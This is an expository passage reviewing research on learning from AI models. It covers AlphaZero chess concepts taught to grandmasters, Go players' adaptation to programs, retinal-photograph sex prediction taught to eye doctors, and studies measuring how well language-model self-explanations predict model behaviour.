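As written, the condition allows a vector of zeros, which scores every position 0, so suppose we also require the chosen line to be ahead by at least 2. The vector (1, 0, 0) meets this requirement, with scores of 3 against 1 and then 5 against 3. So does (0, −2, −2), with −6 against −8 and then −10 against −12. The method picks the first vector because its entries add up to 1, ignoring minus signs, while those of the second add up to 4. The concept is then whatever makes the first neuron active.

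The full method adds rejected lines that branch off later, which gives *v* more conditions to meet. A plan can also be good because it prevents something, and in that case the method reverses the inequality. When AlphaZero rated two lines about equally, the researchers ignored the pair, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The researchers took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, keeping those where two late versions of the program chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. The difference between them comes from something AlphaZero learned late in training, which is less likely to be elementary.

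One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 neurons. A single starting position probably supplies far fewer conditions than that, so many directions would satisfy them. For the same reason, two collections of photographs produced nearly unrelated TCAV vectors for one concept. Choosing the sparsest vector gives a single answer, but it may apply to only one chess position. The researchers expected this to happen often, and also expected to rediscover ideas that people already had.

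### Teaching a weaker network first

To test whether a vector was useful elsewhere, the researchers looked for other positions where it also separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and used them to teach a student.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during training. It could already play chess but did not seem to know the concept: it was the latest version that agreed with the finished program about the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes, by minimising

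loss = Σ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

over the training positions *x*. In this formula, πₜ(*x*) and πₛ(*x*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each possible move, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match. The test was how often the student then chose the teacher's move in prototypes it had not seen.

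A stronger teacher will improve a weaker student with almost any material, so as a control, other students learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The students taught with prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, they did as well on the concept as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. It is a demanding test of whether a concept is useful, but a less clear test of whether it is a single idea. Students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students taught with random positions did. The prototypes may have been better lessons in general, perhaps because they were harder, as well as sharing a particular idea.

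### Comparing the concept with human games

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activity covered for each set. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something extra in these two layers, so the team searched them.

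They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the directions along which each set of games varied most. Imagine a layer with two neurons and the concept vector (3, 4). If human games vary mostly along the first neuron, the best reconstruction from one direction is (3, 0), which misses by 4. If AlphaZero's games vary mostly along the second, the best reconstruction is (0, 4), which misses by 3, so the concept fits AlphaZero's games better. A real concept passed only if it fit AlphaZero's games better no matter how many directions the researchers used.

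Of the concepts that passed the teaching test, 27.1% failed the second test. At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test is somewhat biased towards AlphaZero's games because the vectors came from positions in those games. It also measures what people play, which can differ from what they know. Grandmasters might understand a kind of position but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent in a timed game. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, and that a concept can be closely related to familiar ones and still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces.

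### What the grandmasters scored

Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, a different set for each player. A puzzle was a prototype position, and solving it meant finding AlphaZero's move. There were three phases:

1. The grandmasters solved four puzzles per concept without help.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, with the lines of play that AlphaZero had preferred.
3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each.

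The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the first set twice, so each grandmaster saw between 24 and 32 different positions. The preprint gave the scores as percentages, and the PNAS version adds the counts:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
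| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

(For the fourth player, the preprint has 44% after teaching, which would be 7 of 16. The PNAS version still gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, although 7 of 15 makes it 9.)

An improvement "from 0% to 42%" means five more chess puzzles solved, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more. Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. If the answers were independent, luck alone would produce a rise that large about 2% of the time. Answers from the same player about the same concept are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but luck probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

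The PNAS version also breaks the results down by concept. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average cannot have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.32, though by a much smaller margin.

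The result for any one concept means very little because each phase had only four puzzles. A player who went from two correct to one may have understood the concept and then met a harder puzzle. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which prevents systematic bias but doesn't ensure that two groups of four are equally difficult. They also mention overthinking as a possible reason for poor results.

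### A bishop that takes two moves to reach one square

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on one concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards. In one of the earlier puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, to a square where a black pawn could chase it away. In AlphaZero's main line, the pawn attacks the bishop, which retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen.

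The position is the same as after the grandmaster's move, with the same player to move, except that one black pawn now stands a square further forward. That pawn was part of the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count trades nine points for six. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

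Another puzzle for the concept looks quite different. White makes a modest queen move that protects a pawn and stops a Black knight from advancing. Much later, White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king, which opens the position at a bad time for Black. The grandmaster, who had missed this too, called the queen move "useful" and the later pawn advance "not natural".

In both puzzles, roughly speaking, a quiet move improves a piece and prepares an unusual sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept similarly but warn that their description may not capture it fully, and they concede that the exact common element is not obvious. Every grandmaster already knows that quiet moves can prepare sacrifices. It would be useful to know how to recognise the positions where this works, but the description leaves that out.

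Some concepts may be even harder to learn from examples. The paper illustrates another concept with a position in which White's queen and rooks are massed near a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn with a rook and press the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to White's first row and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure and gives Black time to regroup, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers summarise the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board. A player who followed that as a rule would abandon many winning attacks. To use the concept well, the player needs to know what was wrong with this attack, and the reason may depend on calculation that can't be summarised briefly.

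### Why the scores may have risen

When the researchers taught networks, they compared students that had seen prototypes with students that had seen random positions, but they ran no such comparison with people. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts. They may also have learned from a dozen surprising solutions that the natural move was usually wrong in this study, and started looking for stranger ones. The PNAS version calls this possibility priming and argues that top players have less to gain from the hint because they search for non-obvious moves anyway. That argument is reasonable, but a player who initially scores 0 out of 12 could still benefit a lot from the hint.

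The experiment could have included a control without more players. The four grandmasters studied different concepts, so each could also have solved some puzzles for concepts that only another player had studied. If scores had risen equally on those puzzles, the players would have learned something general about AlphaZero's style. All the puzzles have been published, so someone else could run this test with other strong players, though Schut and colleagues suspect that only players at the very top can be taught the concepts this way.

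The scoring also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a move that was nearly as good scored the same as a blunder. In the terms of Chen, Feng and colleagues, the puzzles test knowledge of *g*, the model's answer, while a chess player wants to know *f*, the best move. AlphaZero is strong enough that the two usually coincide, but a grandmaster could in principle have gained points by switching from one good move to another that AlphaZero preferred.

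All the test puzzles were positions where the concept applied. A grandmaster who began preparing sacrifices in every position might therefore have done well on the puzzles and then lost real games. Including positions that look similar but call for the ordinary move would have shown whether the players could also recognise when the concept did not apply.

Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each had to infer three or four unnamed concepts from four examples of each. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, researchers compared what people wrote with the true rule and found that many successful participants could not state it. That comparison is impossible here because each concept is defined exactly only as a vector. The players did write down their thoughts on each puzzle, and their comments show that they followed and admired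 AlphaZero's plans. But following a plan in one position is much easier than finding one alone in the next. Even after seeing the solution, one player called an idea "very nice" but "hard to spot".

### Putting a name to the concept

Schut and colleagues tried to describe their concepts by linking each concept's vector to the vectors of labelled chess concepts. They linked the bishop-and-queen concept to gaining space (controlling more of the board) and to recapturing pieces. Both links fit the puzzles, but neither would help a player find the move. They point out that any description in existing words will make a concept sound familiar, and that a truly new concept may need a new word.

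Human concepts may be especially hard to find in the layers where a network selects its move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, an 18-layer transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested whether simple classifiers could detect six standard concepts, such as control of the centre, from activity in four of its layers. They adapted one of their three methods from the sparse vectors in the AlphaZero study. In the early layers, the best classifiers reached about 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

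Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's early layers represent chess somewhat as people do and that its later ones drift towards "alien" representations. This fits the decision to look for M−H near the end of AlphaZero's network. However, the decline in classifier accuracy could have a more ordinary cause. Early layers still contain a fairly direct copy of the board, from which a classifier can compute whether a knight is well placed. Later layers have to evaluate a move and can discard information that no longer matters. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a concept has become harder to read out, but not that an unfamiliar concept has replaced it or that the network made no use of the familiar one earlier on.

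They also tested their classifiers on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 10–20% and takes this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. Its table shows smaller drops, from about 1 to 12 percentage points depending on the concept and the method. The classifiers were trained on ordinary chess, so some of the drop may reflect their failure to generalise rather than the network's. The network also plays far worse at Chess960, close to amateur level, which is better evidence that it depends on familiar positions.

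Someone who learned from this network could pick up the same dependence. A concept that works only in positions from standard openings would still help them win standard games, so they would have no reason to suspect its limits until they played from a different starting position.

### What Go players learned from programs

The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but could not ask what would happen if they played their own move. Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this in future work. Go professionals have been able to test their own moves with Go programs since 2017, and researchers have followed the results over thousands of real games.

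Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. They graded each move with Leela Zero, an open-source program of superhuman strength:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

*V* is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If that chance is 54% after the program's move and 50.5% after the player's, the gap is 3.5 percentage points, which was about the average. Unlike the puzzle scoring, this measure gives partial credit for a good second choice.

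AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 gave professionals its moves to study, but their own play barely improved over the next year and a half. Leela Zero became available in October 2017, followed by similar programs and teaching tools. Players could now enter any position, see the estimated chance of winning after each move, and follow the program's replies. After that, the gap between their play and the programs' shrank markedly in the first 50 moves. The review *Computers and chess masters* cites another study in which the quality of Go moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players gaining much more than older ones.

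Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone. Professional Go players who could not use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve. This makes it less likely that players were improving for some other reason, although the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

The timing could have other explanations. The new programs showed more of the reasoning, but they also provided answers for as many positions as players wanted, whereas AlphaGo had left only a collection of games. Players had also had longer to absorb the new style. The programs displayed numbers and sequences of moves, so Go players, like the chess grandmasters, had to work out any general principle themselves.

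The professionals may not have needed an explanation to improve their openings, since early positions recur from game to game and a player can memorise the program's answers. They did not visibly improve between moves 51 and 140, where the gap is widest. Positions in the middle game are nearly always new, so a player can handle them better only by understanding something that carries over from other positions. The grading may add to the difference, because players who copied Leela Zero's openings would score well when Leela Zero graded them. Shin and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the middle game may prevent people from discovering new principles there.

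Go players, however, did more than repeat a few fashionable sequences. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) describes AI programs as a standard tool for serious study, and cites research showing that opening moves became much more varied and improved in quality between 2018 and 2021. *Computers and chess masters* likewise reports that novelty was associated with better decisions. Some of these new moves may have been players' own inventions, and others may have been taken from a program during preparation. Counting how many matched the program's first choice would help separate the two, particularly in positions that no one had prepared.

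## Eye doctors taught to tell sex from retinal photographs

The chess grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's concepts from examples because nobody could state them in words. A team in Vancouver gave its learners more help by turning vague hints from an image network into named measurements, checking them on new patients and teaching the ones that held up.

The task was to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists study such photographs every day but knew of no way to do this. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues described a network that did it almost perfectly. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that eye doctors' guesses about how the network did it ranged from the shape of the blood vessels to traces of mascara.

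The task has no medical use, but it suits an experiment. Hospitals record the sex of nearly every patient, so the right answers are available. Experts start at chance accuracy, so any learning is easy to see.

### From a network to 14 hypotheses

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, worked in four phases, first training a network to tell sex from 3,306 retinal photographs of healthy eyes. They left out diseased eyes so that the network could not use diseases that are more common in one sex. On unseen photographs from two collections, its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, was 0.66 and 0.73. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

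In the second phase, the team looked for ideas. Heatmaps mostly marked the blood vessels and the optic disc, the bright spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The heatmaps looked similar for men and women and, like other heatmaps, showed only locations.

Another technique, feature visualisation, was more suggestive. A program starts with a real photograph and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the network's "male" or "female" output. Photographs pushed towards "male" gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more sharply defined optic disc, while the disc faded in those pushed towards "female". The study's preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), also describes a dark ring appearing around the disc in the "male" versions.

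These images would be weak evidence about the network. The researchers chose the settings that made the images easiest to interpret, and the heatmaps relied partly on guided backpropagation, which in Adebayo and colleagues' study often highlighted tags that the model ignored. But Delavari and colleagues used the images only to form hypotheses. They listed 14 specific differences that might exist between real male and female eyes, such as a larger optic disc in men, and used new photographs to test which were true.

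### Two rounds of testing

The third phase used 100 new photographs, half of them from men. Software traced the blood vessels and counted their branches, and an ophthalmologist supervised the outlining of the optic disc. Nine of the 14 hypotheses passed. If none had been true, about one would have passed by chance. The article's results show ten p-values below 0.05, but one of those measurements, vessel coverage near the centre of vision, is missing from the next round.

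The fourth phase tested nine measurements on another 400 photographs. Five differed significantly between men and women after a correction for running several tests. Effect sizes below are the difference between the average man and the average woman, divided by the typical spread among people of the same sex.

| What differs in men's eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | How often it would identify the man in a random pair |
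|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |

(The last column is calculated from the effect sizes in the 400 photographs, assuming that each measurement follows a bell curve.)

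All five differences shrank in the second round. This is common when researchers pick the most promising results from a small sample, because some of those results are large partly by chance. The second round is therefore more reliable, and the differences it shows are small enough that a man's eye often has fewer branches than a woman's.

The results for total length and for the upper quarter are fragile. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the hypotheses predicted directions, but with two-sided tests only the other three differences would have remained significant. The tests also treated two photographs of the same person as independent evidence, although the 400 photographs came from 297 people.

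A Japanese study discussed below supports the finding of a darker area around the disc, as the same area reflected less green and blue light in men. Ethnicity affects the colour of the retina, and the Vancouver data did not include it, so the Vancouver result could have come from a different ethnic mix among the men and women. Ethnicity is a less likely explanation for the Japanese result because all the volunteers were Japanese.

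### Fifteen minutes of training

The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Participants saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's, and tried to pick the man's without being told whether they were right.

Training took about 15 minutes. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and participants then practised on 50 pairs, seeing the correct answer after each choice. Finally they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

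| Group | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Laypeople | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to a classic study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a job that professionals take years to master. Once researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and pointed it out to novices, the novices quickly did as well as the professionals. The hard part may be finding the feature, and an explanation of a model could help with that.

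The article does not explain why scores were so much higher during practice, but it notes that people got feedback on every practice pair and suggests that the learning may not have lasted into the final test. Feedback on one pair does not reveal the answer to the next, but it may have kept people's attention on the right details. The practice pairs may also have been easier, or people may have tired over the last 100. The study did not test people again later, but a drop of 8 to 14 percentage points within the same session is a reason to doubt that the skill would last a week.

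Every participant both heard the presentation on the five features and practised with feedback. A third group that only practised would have shown how much the features contributed. People can learn from labelled examples alone, and if the participants did so, they learned from the hospital's records rather than from the network.

Ordinary people judging by eye averaged 66%, which is more than the five differences seem to explain. If the differences were independent, a person who measured all of them exactly and combined them perfectly would identify the man in about 65% of pairs. They are far from independent, because an eye with more branches almost always has more nodes. With only the node count and the darkness around the disc, that person would be right about 61% of the time. The participants may have picked up other cues during practice, or the test pairs may have shown larger differences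 than the 400 photographs did. The software may also measure the prominence of the vessels less accurately than people can judge it.

People seem to have at least converged on similar cues, since their scores varied less after training. The standard deviation fell from 6.5 points among the ophthalmologists and 8.0 among the laypeople to about 4 in both groups. If every pair had been equally hard, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, so people probably tended to get the same pairs right.

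### Comparing people with networks

The choice between two photographs allows a direct comparison with a network's AUC. A network gives each photograph a score *s*, which is higher the more "male" the photograph appears to it. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man's photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's:

AUC = P(s(man) > s(woman)) + ½ P(s(man) = s(woman))

Choosing the photograph the network scores higher in each pair, and breaking ties at random, would therefore give the right answer with a probability equal to the network's AUC. People's 66% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of 0.66.

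By this measure, the participants roughly matched the network that inspired their training, which scored 0.66 and 0.73. The comparison is loose because the article does not identify the photographs in the human test, which may have been easier or harder than the network's. Both scored far below the network of Poplin and colleagues, which reached 0.97 after training on about 1.8 million photographs. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.93 with about 174,000.

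Choosing between two eyes is also easier than judging one, as doctors normally have to do. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, 66% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs.

Ipek Oruc, who led the study, takes the gap between 66% and 100% accuracy as a sign that more differences are still undiscovered, according to an article from the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health. The more accurate networks are better evidence for this, because people could also fall short by applying the known differences badly. Some of what those networks use may be impossible to teach. Korot and colleagues' network still identified sex correctly 77% of the time on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected because the retina was not clearly visible.

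### A true pattern, but perhaps not the network's

Delavari and colleagues observe that people ended up about as accurate as the network, and consider this consistent with people having learned everything the team had extracted from the network. But equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared rule, because two judges who each get about 66% of pairs right for unrelated reasons would agree on only about 55% of them.

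The preprint goes further and states that the differences it found "represent those that are used by the CNN model" (a CNN is the type of image network in the study). The reason it gives is that the hypotheses came from the network and not from anatomy, but the origin of a hypothesis can't establish what the network uses. The tests compared men's eyes with women's and did not involve the network's outputs. They show that men's retinas tend to have more vessel branches, but not whether the network uses that difference.

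The network could have relied on something related, such as how strongly the vessels stand out from the background. It could also have relied on a spurious feature, such as signs of age. Networks can estimate age from the retina, and the women in the larger of this network's two training collections were on average 2.7 years older than the men, so signs of age would have helped slightly.

A failed hypothesis does not show that the network ignored the feature. The altered photographs suggested that men have a brighter optic disc with a sharper edge, but real photographs showed no clear difference between the sexes. The altered photographs may have misrepresented what the network used, or the network may have learned a difference that was true only of its training data. The training photographs came from two collections, in which people's average ages were 57 and 82, while the people in the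 later tests averaged 43.

In the terms of Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants improved their knowledge of *f*, the true answer, but nobody measured their knowledge of *g*, the network's answer. The chess puzzles tested knowledge of *g* instead. Knowing *f* is enough for someone who wants to learn about eyes, but an auditor who used the five differences to describe the network could be badly wrong.

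To find out what the network uses, researchers could alter one feature at a time. For example, they might lighten the area around a man's optic disc by the average difference between the sexes and see whether the "male" score falls. Similar edits elsewhere in the photograph would show whether the network reacts to any change. They could then remove the differences in all five features and measure the AUC again. If it fell from 0.73 to nearly 0.5, the five features would account for most of the network's ability to tell the sexes apart, but if it fell only to 0.71, the network would mainly be using something else.

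Researchers could test people on the same question with photographs that the network gets wrong. Those who had learned its rule would make the same mistakes.

### Experiments on other networks

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, ran experiments of this kind on other networks. They trained an image generator alongside a classifier, so that the generator's internal settings would capture the details that affect the classifier's output. They then changed one setting at a time, regenerated the photograph and recorded how the output moved. They kept the settings with the largest effects and discarded any that pushed the output in opposite directions on different images. (This would also discard a feature whose effect depends on another, as with the classifier that accepts pictures that are striped or red but not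 both.)

For a network that predicts sex from retinal photographs, turning up one setting in the explanation method made the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, more visible and pushed the network's output towards "male". This is direct evidence about what the network responds to, though a single setting can change several things in a photograph at once. Experts who viewed the altered images could not describe some of the other changes the method found.

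The expert panel thought the link between visible choroidal vessels and men contradicted earlier research, and suggested that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the men and women in the dataset. Another of the researchers' networks predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye, and thicker eyeliner raised its output. Women are more likely both to wear eyeliner and to have low haemoglobin. The network had apparently learned a real pattern in the data, but a doctor would be mistaken to take eyeliner for a symptom.

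Researchers can also answer a question about a network by choosing photographs carefully, without editing them. Dieck and colleagues suspected that their network, which was 82.9% accurate, might detect a side effect of having two X chromosomes. Each cell in most women's bodies switches off one of the two, which could leave a patchwork of light-sensitive cells with different active X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so should lack the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the hypothesis.

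They also looked for features they could teach. They slid a grey square across each photograph and recorded when the output changed. This drew their attention to the area around the optic disc, and after inspecting hundreds of photographs they settled on the angle between certain veins. In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and judged 50 more without it. They averaged 54%, significantly better than chance but equivalent to only about 56% if they had been choosing between paired photographs. Practice with feedback therefore does not guarantee a large gain. The Vancouver participants learned far more from a similar amount of practice, which is some indirect support for the five features, although the quiz used different photographs and was unsupervised.

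### Starting from what doctors already measure

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, did not use a network at all. They took measurements that eye researchers already knew, such as the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, from 112 young volunteers. A weighted sum of seven of them separated men from women with an AUC of 0.779. (The paper calls this an accuracy of 77.9%.)

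Anyone can read this formula. Most of the gap between the average man's score and the average woman's comes from colour, because the area around the disc is redder in men. Yamashita and colleagues attribute this to men's thinner choroid, which lets its large vessels show through. That fits what Lang and colleagues found when they edited photographs, though their panel had expected the opposite.

On these figures, existing clinical knowledge did better than the Vancouver network and much better than the people trained on its hints. The comparison somewhat favours Yamashita's team, since 112 similar volunteers photographed with one camera are easier to sort than patients from many hospitals. Delavari and colleagues point out that Yamashita's team tested about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. But the approach has since worked reasonably well. In *Association between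 fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report 80.4% for people over 40 and 63.2% for children, and acknowledge that their measurements may still miss some of the differences.

This makes it hard to tell what the network added in Vancouver. An ophthalmologist asked to guess 14 differences without seeing any of its images might also have got five right. The team could have used the copy trained on shuffled labels, which it already had, as a better control. People could have written hypotheses from both networks' images without knowing which network each image came from. If the hypotheses from the real network's images had survived testing more often, those images would clearly have carried information.

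### Hypotheses about diabetic eye disease

The Vancouver group has since applied part of the method to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes two networks trained to tell the sex of patients with the disease. The researchers selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. The networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

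In healthy eyes, the heatmaps had marked the same structures for both sexes. Here they marked the macula, which provides sharp central vision, in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The group suggests that women may be at higher risk of macular oedema, a swelling of the macula, and men at higher risk of the advanced stage, in which fragile new vessels grow.

Doctors would want to know whether this is true, but the study stops at the second of the four phases. The researchers say that heatmaps cannot show which signs of disease the networks used, if any, and that they had no healthy eyes from the same source for comparison. The photographs cannot settle the question of risk either, because the team deliberately balanced disease severity between the sexes. Settling it would require records of which patients went on to develop each complication. Of the 14 hypotheses that the group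 drew from its first set of images, nine failed at least one of the two rounds of testing.

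## Language models that explain their own answers

The Vancouver team had to name the differences in a network's images before anyone could learn from them. A language model can write a reason itself when asked why it gave an answer. This reason is called a self-explanation.

Methods such as SHAP and TCAV calculate an explanation from the model's outputs or internal activity, so the result depends on how the model behaves, even if it is easy to misread. When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation is more generated text. Language models learned to write such text by imitating people's explanations of human decisions, and nothing ensures that the stated reason matches what produced the answer.

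A language model can justify its answer after giving it, or write out its reasoning first, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The written steps then become part of the text from which the model produces its answer, so they can influence it, but the model may still rely on something they leave out.

### The precision score

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations of this kind:

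1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another language model writes altered questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. A reader works out what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each altered question.
4. The model answers the altered questions, and the researchers count how often the reader was right.

The result is the precision score:

precision = correct predictions / altered questions for which the explanation implies an answer

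Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for sparrows, owls, penguins and ostriches too. If the model answers "yes" for the first two and "no" for the others, two of the four expectations are correct, so the precision is 0.5. A question about whether eagles eat fish would not count, because the explanation implies nothing about it. The model is right about penguins, but its explanation still gave the reader a false idea of how it answers.

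A narrower explanation, such as "eagles can fly", would get a perfect score on a few nearly identical questions. The researchers therefore also measure generality, which increases with the variety of questions an explanation covers. For open-ended answers, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) counts a prediction as correct if the model's output falls within the range the reader expected.

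GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, so precision can be used to detect bad explanations. Precision was unrelated to how correct and coherent people found the explanations, which suggests that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more informative.

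However, the score also counts every answer the reader could have guessed without the explanation. Hase and Bansal's before-and-after comparison avoids this problem.

### Twenty-eight people and two model judges

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made that comparison with 28 student volunteers. The volunteers saw yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered, and predicted its answers to altered versions. In a second round they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The study used 50 original questions, each altered in seven ways:

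| Altered question | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | "If there were a president instead of a king, …" | 36% | 40% |
| Added fact | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, …" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | "a car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
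| Stronger or weaker quantity | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700, while average confidence rose more clearly, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but they report no significance test, and chance could easily produce such a small gain in accuracy. The explanations always came in the second round, so practice may also have contributed.

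One example shows why the explanations helped so little. GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explained that Oscars differ from pins in purpose, shape and weight, and that the game would damage them. In the altered question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. This removes the objections about shape and weight but not those about purpose and damage, and readers cannot tell from the explanation which of them mattered.

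Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when the new question depended on a criterion the model had mentioned. But explanations could also mislead, as when one participant took a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs as a sign of how the model would answer about police officers.

Two language models also predicted the answers as judges. With explanations, the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rose by an average of about 31 percentage points, and that of the stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. On their own, these results would suggest that self-explanations are very informative.

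Most of the difference from the human result probably arises because people had to choose yes or no, while a judge could decline to guess and the researchers counted that as wrong. For one set of questions, explanations increased the share that the weaker judge was willing to answer from 57% to 91%. Its accuracy on all questions rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33.

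The judges were also poor stand-ins for individual people. The weaker judge gave the same yes/no prediction as the participants about 60% of the time, and the stronger judge about 57%. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

### Predicting the answer without the explanation

A model judge can also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), judges predicted how text classifiers would label new texts, such as short biographies of dentists or surgeons. Some judges received explanations of the classifier, and others received only a task description and the class names.

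The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%. Judges given no information about the classifier scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of its errors, perhaps because the same texts are confusing for both. Adding explanations, whether concepts, attributions or written reasons, usually changed the scores only slightly. The gains were clearest on the hard task of telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

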